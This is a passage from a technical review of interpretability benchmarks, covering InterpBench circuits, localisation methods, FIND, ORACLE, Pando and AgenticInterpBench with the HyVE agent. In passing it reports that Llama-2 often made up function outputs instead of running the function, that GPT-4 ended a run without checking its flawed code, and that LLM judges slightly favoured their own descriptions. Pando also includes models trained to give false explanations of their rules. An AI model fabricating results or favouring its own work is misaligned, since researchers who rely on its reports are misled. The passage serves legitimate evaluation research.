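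The remaining network performs indirect object identification (IOI), the task that a 26-head circuit performs in GPT-2 small. For example, when a sentence says that John and Mary went shopping and Mary then handed some milk to, the model should supply the name John. Gupta and colleagues wrote a simplified version of that circuit with three parts. The first finds a name that occurs twice, the second passes this information on, and the third makes every name except the repeated one more likely. The network has six layers of four heads each, and each part of the circuit is assigned a whole layer, so the answer key is coarser than for the RASP tasks.

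Many of the circuits are very small, because about 40 of the 59 TracrBench tasks treat each element separately and need only a single MLP. The answer key lists the connections in the circuit, and Khan and colleagues later added descriptions of what the components do. But training constrained only the output of each head and left open whether the information a head receives determines where it attends or what it copies, so methods get no credit for distinguishing the two.

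### Did the circuit survive training?

Gupta and colleagues checked this on 16 of the RASP networks and the IOI network. They patched every component with its output on another input and counted how often the network's answer changed. For numerical tasks, a difference of 0.05 or more counted as a change.

In 14 of the 16 RASP networks, patching any one component outside the circuit changed at most 1% of the answers. The worst case was frac_prevs, where patching one such component changed 9%. Patching a component inside the circuit usually had a large effect, and in 11 of the 16 networks patching any one of them changed practically every answer. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the training without the strictness loss, several components outside the circuits had substantial effects, so plain IIT does not give a reliable answer key.

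This check uses the same type of intervention as the training, so it is fairly easy to pass. Replacing each component's output with its average gave similar results, but replacing it with zeros did not. In frac_prevs, zeroing a single component outside the circuit changed up to 43% of the answers. In a network that compares the shares of opening and closing tokens, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed 75% of the answers.

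This can happen because the strictness loss penalises a component only if replacing its output with its output from another input makes a difference. A component that writes the same vector on every input therefore passes. Later components can come to depend on that constant, and zeroing it then breaks the computation. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be "entirely true", but point out that many researchers already consider zero ablation unreliable. Zeroing can therefore be misleading in tests that use these networks, although it gives perfect results on compiled ones.

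The results were also worse when Gupta and colleagues tested faithfulness by replacing everything outside the circuit with averages at once. Accuracy ranged from 63% to 100% on the 14 classification tasks, but it was 52.5% on the task with opening and closing tokens and zero on frac_prevs. Most of the frac_prevs answers were off by between 0.1 and 0.5. Raising the tolerance to 0.25 increased accuracy to 84%, but 0.25 is a large error for a fraction between 0 and 1. Gupta and colleagues reply that replacing many components together pushes a network into states it never normally reaches, and that this also happens in ordinary trained networks. This is a fair point, but it also means that a known circuit can get a poor faithfulness score.

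Part of the trouble may come from how the early networks were trained to keep components outside the circuit from affecting the output. The original algorithm patched only one of these components at a time, so several of them could compensate for one another. For the 69 newer networks, Gupta and colleagues patched a random selection of these components together, half of them on average. They also summed the three losses and made a single update, which made training more stable. On the final validation, the newer networks passed at least 99.9% of the swaps inside the circuit and 99.6% of those outside it.

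### Do the networks look natural?

Gupta and colleagues trained a third version of frac_prevs in the ordinary way, on inputs and correct answers only, and compared its distribution of weights with those of the other two versions. The KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for the semi-synthetic one.

They also compared how the networks respond to ACDC, a localisation method. They ran it at many thresholds, each time replacing everything outside the selected circuit with averages and measuring the remaining accuracy. Across five tasks, the semi-synthetic networks' accuracies had an average correlation of 0.80 with those of ordinary networks, compared with 0.57 for compiled networks. Networks trained with plain IIT were slightly closer to ordinary ones on both measures, with a divergence of 0.12 and a correlation of 0.86. The strictness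 loss may make networks slightly less realistic, though Gupta and colleagues consider the differences too small to support a conclusion.

These results show that semi-synthetic networks are no longer full of zeros and that ablation degrades them much as it degrades ordinarily trained networks. They are much weaker evidence about whether a network would have learned the same algorithm by itself, since very different algorithms can have similar distributions of weights.

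### How localisation methods score

Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on the 16 main RASP networks: ACDC, SP on components, SP on connections, edge attribution patching (EAP), and EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection without patching them one by one. EAP-IG averages the gradients over several steps, which makes the estimate slower to compute but more accurate.

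The paper shows the AUROCs only as plots, but it gives statistical comparisons. A randomly drawn ACDC score is higher than a randomly drawn EAP score about 91% of the time. The figure is 74% against SP on components and only 54% against SP on connections, though that difference is still statistically significant. The comparisons could not distinguish ACDC from EAP-IG. The new networks revealed a difference between ACDC and SP that earlier tests by Conmy and colleagues had not clearly shown.

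ACDC also did worse on semi-synthetic circuits than on compiled ones. Its score, measured by connections, was at least as high on the compiled version of a task in all but five cases. This supports the original complaint that compiled networks are too easy.

EAP's poor result may be due more to the networks than to the method. EAP relies on gradients, which Gupta and colleagues found to be very small in these networks, possibly because they had trained each network until it passed every swap. There is no reason to expect the same difficulty in a language model.

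*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for localisation methods, makes it possible to compare results on built and learned circuits. Its IOI task includes a new network with a known circuit, based on the InterpBench approach, alongside GPT-2 and larger language models. For the built network, the score is the AUROC over connections. The language models have no answer key, so their score measures how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuits of many sizes. Lower is better:

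| Method | Built network (AUROC, higher is better) | GPT-2 (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Patching every connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

One variant of EAP-IG takes its steps along the inputs, and the other takes them along the internal activations. The information flow routes method compares the vectors that components read and write, without any intervention.

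The rankings differ considerably. Patching every connection in turn did worse than random on the built network but better than any other method on GPT-2. Information flow routes tied with a version of EAP-IG on the built network but did far worse than it on both language models. EAP, the weakest method on InterpBench, did reasonably well here.

Several things could explain this disagreement. *MIB* has only one built network, and exhaustive patching is so slow that it had to run on fewer examples. Exhaustive patching also tests each connection separately, so it can miss what happens when several change together. In addition, one kind of score compares a method's circuit with the known circuit, while the other measures whether it reproduces the model's behaviour. The disagreement shows that we cannot assume a method's rank on one built network will hold elsewhere, but it does not prove that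 built networks are a poor guide to learned ones.

### Trained to match, or trained to solve?

A network trained on a task without constraints may learn a different solution from the one in the program, as most of Weiss and colleagues' trained networks seem to have done. SIIT uses ordinary gradient training but prevents such alternatives, so the network learns the algorithm the programmer chose.

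The strictness loss also removes the robustness to single patches that is typical of learned circuits. Patching a component in the circuit of Gupta and colleagues' IOI network changed the answer 99% of the time in the median case, compared with less than 3% of the time on average for the corresponding circuit in GPT-2 small. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the GPT-2 circuit is more spread out or has more redundancy, so other components make up for the patched one. An investigator working on InterpBench rarely has to deal with this, so a single patch usually gives a clear result, as it did when HyVE tested the MLP in frac_prevs.

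Gupta and colleagues accept that their networks are small and that each performs only one algorithm. They argue that the benchmark is still useful as a minimum requirement, because a method that cannot find the right circuit in these networks will not give faithful results in the most advanced language models. They suggest training networks with many circuits as a next step.

This argument is strongest when a method fails for a general reason, such as mistaking a component that only correlates with the answer for one that causes it. It is weaker when the failure comes from something peculiar to the training. Small gradients put EAP at a disadvantage, and constant outputs can mislead anyone who uses zero ablation, but neither result shows that the method would fail on a language model. Researchers therefore need to find out why a method or an agent failed before counting a low score against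 it. This is easier with an interpretability agent than with a fixed algorithm, because the agent leaves a record of the experiments it chose and the conclusions it drew.

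## How well do agents describe functions whose rules are known?

An agent studying a synthetic function only has to choose inputs and interpret the outputs, so such functions are the simplest setting for testing whether a language model can experiment at all. Schwettmann and colleagues built a test called FIND for this purpose in 2023. It has more than 2,000 problems, compared with 19 and 54 in two earlier tests of language models as explainers.

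### What FIND contains

A thousand of the functions take a number and return a number. Each starts from a familiar formula, such as a straight line, a sine wave or |x|, and many add a complication. Some combine two formulas, add random noise to the output, or return values close to the function's overall average on some interval. Others replace the formula with a small neural network trained to approximate it. Each complication affects about 15% of the numeric functions.

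Another thousand functions take strings, and 70% of these chain two simple operations. One moves the last letter of a word forward in the alphabet and then reverses the word, so "apple" becomes "applf" and then "flppa".

The remaining functions take words. A concept function returns a number between 0 and 1 for how closely a word relates to a hidden concept, such as plants. The language model Vicuna-13B produces this number. Its instructions are to answer 1 if the word relates to the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and the function returns

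s = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that Vicuna gives to the two answers. Words that people had linked to a concept scored 0.85 on average and unrelated words 0.08, so these functions follow their rules well but not perfectly. Of the 200 concept functions, 60 respond to either of two concepts, in imitation of neurons that do the same. There are also factual relations, such as the country-to-capital function with its exception for South America.

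### Two kinds of score

An agent ends its work on a function with a description in words. For numbers and strings it also writes Python code that should reproduce the function, and Schwettmann and colleagues run this code to see how close it comes. For numeric functions, they compute a normalised squared error,

NMSE = E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²]

where f is the true function, g is the agent's code, and E is the average over x from −128 to 128. The code passes if the error is below 0.1. For string functions, the output has to match exactly on a set of ten test inputs.

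A version of Vicuna-13B, fine-tuned as a judge, evaluates the descriptions of string and word functions. The judge reads a description and three input-output pairs, only one of which comes from the function, and picks the pair that fits the description. If the description says the function maps countries to capitals, the judge should choose (Germany, Berlin) over (Germany, Europe) or (ruby, red). The judge makes ten such choices for each description, and random guessing would get a third of them right.

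A vague description can do well on this test. Suppose an agent says that the string function above only reverses the word. Its code would turn "apple" into "elppa" and fail, but the judge would probably still choose "flppa" over "APPLE" or "bpple". The test also gives little weight to exceptions. When a relation has one, only two of the ten choices involve it, so an agent that overlooks it can still score about 0.8.

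### GPT-4's results

GPT-4 was the best of the four models that Schwettmann and colleagues tried. Its success rates were as follows:

| Functions | Score | Experiments only | Examples only | Examples, then experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Code | 0.33 | – | – |
| Strings | Code | 0.23 | – | – |
| Strings | Description | 0.82 | – | – |
| Concepts | Description | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Relations | Description | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

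Schwettmann and colleagues report that the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. These results are dated, since GPT-4 is several generations old. The weaker models of the time barely experimented. Llama-2 averaged 1.4 rounds of queries per function, compared with 4.1 for GPT-4, and it often made up a function's output instead of running the function. When it worked without examples, its descriptions of strings and concepts were no better than chance.

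GPT-4 could experiment sensibly once it had a lead. On one concept function, its first words included "car", which scored 0.98, while the others scored almost nothing. It then tried other vehicles. "Bus" scored 0.98, "train" 0.13 and "boat" close to zero, and in a final round motorcycles and scooters scored higher than helicopters and submarines. GPT-4 concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles. The hidden concept was road transport, so the answer was nearly right but a little too broad, given the low score for "train".

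GPT-4 had more trouble finding a lead, because it tended to begin with common words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a concept as specific as arachnids or *The New York Times*. When Schwettmann and colleagues gave it ten words to start with, two of them related to the concept, its score on concepts rose from 0.56 to 0.89. But it also scored 0.89 when it had those examples and ran no experiments, so experimenting did not raise its score on this type of function. Experiments did help on relations, where GPT-4 scored 0.92 with both examples and experiments.

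With a trained network, nobody knows in advance which two words to put on the list. Researchers usually find such examples by running a large dataset through the network and keeping the inputs that activate a neuron most. An agent without a tool for this would have the same problem as GPT-4 starting from "apple".

### The tanh function

One of the numeric functions that GPT-4 got wrong was

f(x) = −4.5 tanh((2π/5.9)(x − 5.7)) + 5.2

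The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. With these numbers, f stays near 9.7 for low values of x, drops steeply around x = 5.7, and stays near 0.7 after that.

GPT-4 first queried the ends and the middle of the range, and got 9.7 at −128 and at 0, and 0.7 at 128. Six more points showed that the drop lay between −50 and 50, so it queried every whole number in that interval. This gave the agent all the data it needed, including values of 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7.

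The mistake came afterwards. GPT-4 wrote that the function falls between −6 and 0, with some noise, and equals 0.7 for everything above 0. The function has no noise, and the agent's own measurements contradicted the rest:

| x | True value | Agent's code |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 9.7 | 7.45 |
| 0 | 9.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 8.05 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 3.81 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.7 |

GPT-4 had measured the value at 0 in its first query. Checking the finished code against the data would have exposed the error, but GPT-4 ended the run without doing so and wrote only that the code could be refined further.

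This description would still pass the numeric test. Summed over the whole range, the squared error is about 520 and the squared function is about 12,600, so the NMSE is 0.04. The code is badly wrong on only about 12 of the 256 units, and the long flat stretch at 9.7 dominates the average. An agent could also miss a corrupted interval and still pass. If a function equals |x| except between 20 and 30, where it returns 64, code that omits the exception has an NMSE of only 0.01.

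GPT-4's score of 0.33 on numeric code therefore looks worse than it did at first, because two thirds of its programs failed a test that programs can pass despite mistakes of this size. Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that language models capture a function's overall behaviour but miss local details. Those details often matter in interpretability, where a typical goal is to find a model that behaves well except on one narrow group of inputs.

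### Later models on similar tasks

In *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on ORACLE, a 2025 suite of 96 hidden systems. They designed it to test general reasoning, but a model has to do the same work as a black-box interpretability agent. The hidden system may be an algorithm, a logic circuit, a set of moving objects, a cipher, a puzzle or an opponent in a game. The model usually gets ten queries and must then predict the system's output on inputs it has not tried. Each prediction is either right or wrong, so no judge is needed.

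OpenAI's o3 ranked first among the 19 models in five of the six categories. It was more than 70% accurate on most of the easy systems and about 40% accurate on most of the hard ones. The easy algorithms include bubble sort, and the hard ones include heapsort. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so today's best models would probably score higher.

Yin and colleagues also tested whether models adapt their experiments to earlier results. They gave three strong models ten queries under two conditions. In one, the model saw each answer before choosing its next query. In the other, it chose all its queries before seeing any answers. A model that adapts should do better in the first condition, but the three models did about equally well in both.

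Their choices of query help to explain this. On a circuit built around XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, o4-mini used nearly all its queries on inputs containing at most a single 1. XOR and OR give the same result on such inputs and differ only when both inputs are 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro tested a zigzag cipher with single letters and short words. Such a cipher normally rearranges the letters of a message, so a single letter would come back unchanged. Both models scored zero on these systems, which Yin and colleagues had classed as easy.

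The comparison covers only three models and two of the six categories, so it can't establish that language models in general do not adapt. But it does separate gathering useful data from interpreting them, two abilities that a single score combines. GPT-4 gathered the right data on the tanh function but misread them, while these models never gathered data that could have settled the question. An agent that misreads good data needs to check its conclusions, while one that gathers uninformative data needs better experiments.

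### Rules trained into a language model

In FIND, the rule is either in a program or in Vicuna's instructions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) put the rule into a language model's weights instead, so that they could test whether looking inside the model helps. They fine-tuned 720 copies of the small language model Gemma-2-2B to answer yes or no according to a hidden decision tree. In one scenario, the model reads ten facts about a car, such as its price, colour and condition, and says whether to buy it. A tree of depth 1 uses one of these facts, and might recommend every car from 2010 or earlier. A tree of depth 4 uses four facts and has 15 branch points.

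A complication is that a language model can sometimes simply state its rule. If an agent with a white-box tool does well on such a model, the tool may have contributed nothing that a question would not have revealed. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained some models to give a true explanation after each answer, some to give a false one based on unrelated fields, and some to give none. They also prove a limit on how much a tool can add:

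0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here Acc is the best accuracy anyone could reach with the information in brackets. D stands for the queries and their answers, V for the model's explanation, and W for the tool's output. X is a new input, and Y is the model's answer to it. The term I measures how much W reveals about Y beyond what D, V and X already do. If the explanation reveals the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can improve accuracy.

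In Pando, the agent (GPT-5.1) receives ten randomly chosen inputs with the model's answers and, in most conditions, one tool's output on the same inputs. From these it writes down a rule, and GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 other inputs. The agent does not choose its own experiments, so Pando tests how well a language model uses evidence but not how well it gathers evidence.

Several of the tools need a word of explanation. Gradients measure how much a tiny change to each field's internal representation would shift the model from no towards yes, and RelP (relevance patching) computes a similar score with a modified calculation. The logit lens translates the model's internal state at each layer into words. A sparse autoencoder splits that state into features, each with a short label, and circuit tracing draws a graph of how such features influence one another. The accuracies, in per cent,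 were:

| Added to the ten queries | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |

Only RelP and gradients reliably beat the queries alone. The other tools made almost no difference. Asking the model worked best when it had learned to give truthful answers. At depth 4, every method scored between 57% and 61%, not far above guessing. Ten yes-or-no answers carry at most ten bits, which is too little to determine 15 branches.

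The tools differed more in how well they helped the agent find the right fields. Zhong and colleagues measured this with an F1 score, which combines the share of named fields that are correct with the share of correct fields that the agent names. For models without explanations, the score was 78.4% with RelP and 61.6% with queries alone. Agents with RelP often identified the fields that mattered but not the thresholds.

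One model, whose rule was to buy any used car, shows why the other tools failed. RelP gave the highest score to the car's condition, with price a fairly close second. The sparse autoencoder, in one version, returned features about BMWs, vehicle safety and car models, some of which did mention condition. These features are active because the input describes a car, so the list doesn't distinguish fields the model merely read from fields its decision depends on. RelP also did better in a statistical analysis. Whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, but only about 2% of the variation in the logit lens's scores.

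RelP's advantage depends partly on the restriction to a few random queries. With three queries, its lead over queries alone was about 10 percentage points, and the lead shrank as the number of queries grew. Zhong and colleagues establish which fields a model uses by changing one field at a time, holding the others fixed, and seeing whether the answer changes. An agent that could choose its own queries could do much the same thing without looking inside the model. The researchers call such adaptive querying a natural next step.

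Claude Code, a programming agent, also spent about 25 hours trying to improve the interpretability agent. It tried 78 versions and raised accuracy on the car models from 80.7% with RelP to 82.7%, a difference within the margin of error. It found no source of information that worked better than gradients.

### What changed when the models were retrained

Fine-tuning a model on 100,000 yes-or-no answers can damage its other abilities, and that damage might cause a tool to fail. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found such damage in Pando's models. It compared the 80 car models without explanations with the original Gemma. The models reached 86% of Gemma's score for ordinary conversation, but only 47% on a measure of how far their reasoning still resembled Gemma's.

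Zhong and colleagues had trained the 80 models to produce the right answer directly. Wang and colleagues then retrained them all with the same trees, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one answer to another. Like the originals, the retrained models followed their rules at least 95% of the time. They also recovered to about 94% of Gemma's conversation score and 88% on the reasoning measure.

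When Wang and colleagues ran nine of Pando's methods on both sets, the logit lens tended to improve most on the models that had regained the most general ability. After allowing for tree depth, changes in their four measures of a model's condition accounted for 25% of the variation in the logit lens's improvement. Circuit tracing showed a weaker link that depended on individual models, and the other seven methods showed no reliable link. This is only a correlation. It suggests that the logit lens may have done poorly in Pando partly because of how the models were made, but it doesn't overturn the result that gradients did best.

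The retraining study also showed that tree depth is a flawed measure of difficulty. The answers at the ends of a tree are random, so both sides of a branch can lead to the same answer, in which case the branch has no effect. Ten of the 20 trees of depth 2 depended on only one field. This affected the results for the original models. Agents recovered a rule more accurately when the model that had learned it had better general knowledge, even if they saw only ten answers and never interacted with the model, so its general knowledge could not have helped them. The pattern probably arose because simple rules are easy to guess and also do less damage to a model's general knowledge when it learns them.

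Wang and colleagues let an agent freely investigate their own set of models, which give biased answers to medical questions. The agent, which ran on Gemma 4, could question each model for up to 15 turns and, in some conditions, use a white-box tool. Without tools it used 3.4 turns on average. Its success closely followed how often a model mentioned the bias in its own reasoning, which was 79% of the time for a bias about race and 9% for one about age. Tools helped with the race bias, but one of them made results worse on the age bias. That tool altered a model's reply to mention lithium, a drug unrelated to the bias, and in one run the agent spent its remaining turns investigating lithium and never tested whether the patient's age mattered.

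### A correct rule and the mechanism behind it

An agent can predict most of a model's answers without finding its rule. Wang and colleagues ran the RelP version of the agent five times on one car model whose tree used fuel economy, interior and horsepower. None of the runs recovered the tree. The best run predicted 87% of the answers with a rule based on interior, price and fuel economy, although the tree does not use price. The other runs proposed different rules and scored between 47% and 77%.

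Even when an agent finds the right rule, the rule doesn't determine the mechanism, as with the two ways of computing frac_prevs. The string function that turns "apple" into "flppa" could change the last letter and then reverse the word, or reverse the word and then change the first letter. Both procedures give the same output for every string, so FIND scores both answers as correct.

The same applies to Pando, even though its agents receive information from inside the model. Zhong and colleagues do not claim that their models store decision trees. Training rewarded a model for giving the tree's answers, which can be computed in many ways. They also tested a method that uses neither the model's internals nor a language model. It generates 200,000 random trees, keeps those that agree with the ten known answers, and takes a vote among them on new inputs. This scored 77.1% on models without explanations,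 compared with 79.7% for RelP, and the two scored almost the same on models with false explanations. The voting method has an advantage because it assumes, correctly, that the rule is a tree. But it came this close without internal evidence, so a score near 80% cannot show that an agent understands what happens inside the model.

Even RelP only ranks inputs, such as price and condition, by their influence on the decision. It does not show which layer compares the price with a threshold or which attention heads carry the result to the end of the prompt. An agent that worked this out would get no credit for it in Pando, because Zhong and colleagues specified only the rule, and training determined how the model computes it.

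Knowing a function's mechanism as well as its rule can help predict its output on unfamiliar inputs. Some of FIND's numeric functions are small networks trained to imitate a formula on inputs between −100 and 100. If the formula is a sine wave, "a sine wave" may be an excellent description within that range. But these networks build every curve from straight segments, so their output must continue in a straight line far enough outside the range. Someone who knew only the rule would wrongly expect it to keep oscillating.

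## How well do agents explain circuits whose parts are known?

To check whether an agent understands a mechanism, researchers need an answer key that covers the mechanism's parts as well as the rule it implements. Khan and colleagues wrote one for 84 of the InterpBench networks and called the benchmark AgenticInterpBench. Its circuits contain 163 components (120 MLPs and 43 attention heads). The average circuit has 1.94 components and the largest has ten. The agent is given a list of each circuit's components, so it has to explain them but not find them.

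### What the agent has to produce

Along with the list, the agent gets the network and five example inputs with their outputs, but no description of the task. It must give each component one of five role tags, describe in a sentence what that component does, and state what the whole circuit computes. For frac_prevs, the correct tags are "indicator" for the MLP and "aggregator" for the head.

The five tags, with an illustration of each, are:

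| Tag | Type of component | What it does | Illustration | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | MLP | Turns the value at each position into another, non-binary value | Squares a number | 72 |
| Combiner | MLP | Merges two or more earlier results into one | Multiplies a number by a count | 33 |
| Indicator | MLP | Detects a property of one token and outputs yes or no | Marks the x's | 15 |
| Aggregator | Attention head | Summarises several positions as a count, fraction or total | Averages the marks | 32 |
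| Router | Attention head | Copies content from one position to another | Moves the last letter to the front | 11 |

The tags come from the RASP programs. InterpBench lists which trained component corresponds to which part of the compiled transformer, and each part comes from a known line of the program. In frac_prevs, the MLP is tagged as an indicator because it traces back to the line that tests whether a token is x, and the head is tagged as an aggregator because it traces back to an `aggregate` over all positions so far. Khan and colleagues traced every component this way and wrote the descriptions by hand.

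Some of the tags are hard to tell apart. Indicators and mappers both work on one position at a time and differ only in whether the output is binary. An MLP that computes whether a number is prime is an indicator, while one that computes its square is a mapper, although both could be lookup tables in the compiled network. Routers and aggregators both come from `aggregate` and differ in whether the head copies one position or summarises several.

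The benchmark leaves out indirect object identification because that circuit is so well known that a model might repeat the published explanation from memory. Khan and colleagues expect the variety of the other tasks to reduce this risk. Some risk remains, because a model could recognise frac_prevs, the main example in Lindner and colleagues' paper on Tracr.

### How HyVE works through a circuit

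HyVE, the agent whose work on the frac_prevs MLP appeared earlier, studies one component at a time, taking into account its conclusions about the previous ones. It starts with an observation stage, in which its instructions forbid any intervention. The agent writes a plan listing what to look at, which internal values it needs and what pattern it expects. It then writes code to carry out the plan and summarises the results in words.

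Next the agent proposes a hypothesis, which should specify what the component computes, which tokens or positions it works on, and what it contributes to later components. The agent must then design an intervention whose result would support or refute the hypothesis, run it, and choose one of the two verdicts. It is instructed to prefer "refute" if the result is ambiguous. A refuted hypothesis goes back to the previous step with a note on which claim failed.

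HyVE doesn't see the five tags until it has finished examining every component. Khan and colleagues withheld them because an agent that knew the tags might look for evidence that fits one of them. HyVE then tags and describes each component, writes an ungraded account of how information flows between the components, and states the task.

The agent can read a library of helper functions for tasks such as ablation and activation patching, and it can write its own code. Each program starts fresh, so it can't reuse variables from the previous one.

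HyVE limits the agent to three hypotheses per component and five attempts at running code in each stage that involves code. After the fifth attempt, the agent must draw a conclusion from the evidence it has. If it finds support for none of its three hypotheses, HyVE keeps the most recent one as a tentative explanation and moves on. The score therefore covers some explanations that the agent's own experiments failed to support.

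### The results

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE on four language models. Three are proprietary, and the fourth, Qwen-3-Coder-30B, is a model that they ran on their own hardware. All scores are out of 1:

| Model | Tag accuracy | Description quality | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

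A tag is right if it matches the answer key exactly. Judges give a description 2 points if it is correct, 1 if partly correct and 0 if wrong, and the table shows the average divided by two. A task description counts as either right or wrong.

Gemini identified about 70 of the 84 tasks, Claude 63, GPT-5.4 53 and Qwen 21. Gemini's seven-task lead over Claude is not large on a benchmark of this size, but Gemini was also ahead when Khan and colleagues ran each model three times on 31 of the circuits. Its task accuracy averaged 0.86 (standard deviation 0.01), compared with 0.72 (0.05) for Claude. One lucky run therefore doesn't explain the lead, though a different selection of tasks might change it. The two models did almost equally well on descriptions.

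The averages for descriptions are hard to interpret because they mix correct and partly correct answers. Let c be the share of correct descriptions and p the share of partly correct ones. For Gemini,

c + p/2 = 0.59

and since c + p can't exceed 1, c must lie between 0.18 and 0.59. The best model may have described more than half of the components correctly, or fewer than a fifth. For GPT-5.4, an average of 0.46 is lower than it would have scored if every description had been partly correct.

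### How much can an agent score without experiments?

Tag accuracy makes all four models look competent, but an agent can get most of the way there without running anything. Because mappers are so common, tagging every component as a mapper would score 72/163, or 0.44. An agent can improve on this by using the type of each component, which it knows from the component's name. In the answer key every MLP is a mapper, a combiner or an indicator, and every head is an aggregator or a router. Calling every MLP a mapper and every head an aggregator would give

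(72 + 32)/163 = 104/163 ≈ 0.64

HyVE's instructions don't state which tags belong to which component type, but the definitions make this fairly obvious given knowledge of how transformers work, since only attention heads move information between positions. The agent also isn't told which tags are most common, but "mapper" is a natural default for an MLP because the tag's definition covers almost any calculation on a single value.

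This rule gets 59 components wrong without using any activations. Claude got about 34 wrong, Gemini 39, GPT-5.4 42 and Qwen 54. Qwen got only about five fewer wrong than the rule, so its score of 0.67 is not evidence that it learned anything from its experiments. The three stronger models did clearly better than the rule, but they differed from each other by at most eight components.

The repeated runs also suggest that a model can tag components well but often fail to identify the task they perform. On those 31 circuits, Qwen's tags were nearly as accurate as Claude's (0.75 against 0.78), but Qwen identified only 29% of the tasks, while Claude identified 72%.

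A more demanding measure would average the accuracy over the five tags, so that each tag counts equally. The rule would then score 0.40, because it is right about every mapper and aggregator and wrong about everything else.

Task accuracy is also a weak measure because the agent can often work out the task from the five examples without looking inside the network. In one task, the network turns 2, 4, 6 into 6, 12, 18. It could be multiplying each number by three or by the length of the sequence, and an example of a different length would show which. HyVE encourages this approach by instructing the agent to check its task description against at least two examples, and to go by the examples if they conflict with what it found about the components.

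That is sensible advice for describing the task correctly, but it makes task accuracy similar to a black-box score like FIND's. The main difference is that the agent doesn't choose the inputs. A correct task description therefore shows little about whether the agent understood the circuit.

Description quality is the most informative of the three scores because the agent has to describe what a particular component does in a particular task. But the agent can sometimes infer this from the examples, especially in the many circuits that consist of a single MLP. If the examples show that the network squares every number, the agent can conclude that the MLP does the squaring. Descriptions therefore test mechanistic understanding mainly in the larger circuits, where the components could divide the work in several ways and still produce the same outputs.

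### Can the judges be trusted?

Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, grade the descriptions of components and tasks against the answer key, and the lower of their two scores counts for each item. Khan and colleagues chose the lower score because they consider crediting a false claim about a mechanism worse than giving too little credit to an incomplete one. Using the lower score also prevents a judge from raising its own model's score, which matters because both judges are also among the models being tested.

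The two judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, showed slight signs of favouring their own descriptions. GPT-5.4 accepted 73% of its own task descriptions, while Gemini accepted 67% of them. Gemini accepted 90% of its own task descriptions, while GPT-5.4 accepted 85% of them. On component descriptions, Gemini was more generous than GPT-5.4 to all three proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 itself. Both judges ranked the four models in the same order on tasks. On components, they differed only on the order of Claude and Gemini, whose scores were almost equal.

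Taking the lower score makes the published results slightly pessimistic, because it lowers them wherever the judges disagree. Claude's descriptions, for example, scored 0.59 with one judge and 0.68 with the other, and the reported figure is 0.58.

The researchers also compared the judges with people. Two graduate students in computer science independently rated the work of all four models on 10 tasks with 17 components, without knowing which model had written what. Agreement between raters is usually measured by Cohen's kappa,

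κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For example, two raters who agree on 90% of items when chance would produce 50% have a kappa of 0.8. For descriptions of components, Khan and colleagues used a version that treats a disagreement between "correct" and "wrong" as more serious than one between neighbouring grades.

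| What the raters graded | Between the two people | Between people and judges |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of components | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Descriptions of tasks | 0.96 | 0.80 |

The comparison in the last column uses the lower of the two human scores, as with the judges. The values are high, and a larger sample with only GPT-5.4 and Claude gave similar ones, which shows that the judges apply the answer key much as people do. This doesn't test whether the answer key itself is right, because the people graded against it too.

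One agent wrote that the averaging head in frac_prevs attends mainly to the x's and computes a running fraction from what it reads. Judges gave this description 1 point out of 2. The head does compute the fraction, but according to the answer key it attends equally to all positions so far.

The other description concerns a head in a network that extracts the unique tokens from a sequence. The head counts how many times the current token has appeared so far. The agent wrote that the head mostly preserves "local state" at positions with the token c, and sometimes pulls in a weak, largely unimportant signal from elsewhere. This description scored 0. It doesn't mention counting, though it may be a fair summary of some activations the agent looked at.

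### Where the explanations go wrong

To find the source of such mistakes, Khan and colleagues examined the steps of the loop separately. One of them rated whether each hypothesis followed from the agent's own observations, on a scale from 0 to 2. The two students rated whether each planned intervention would really test the hypothesis, on the same scale. Both ratings cover the same 17 components. The last column of this table covers the whole benchmark and gives the share of programs that ran without an error:

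| Model | Hypothesis follows from observations | Plan tests the hypothesis | Code runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.94 | 1.24 | 0.93 |
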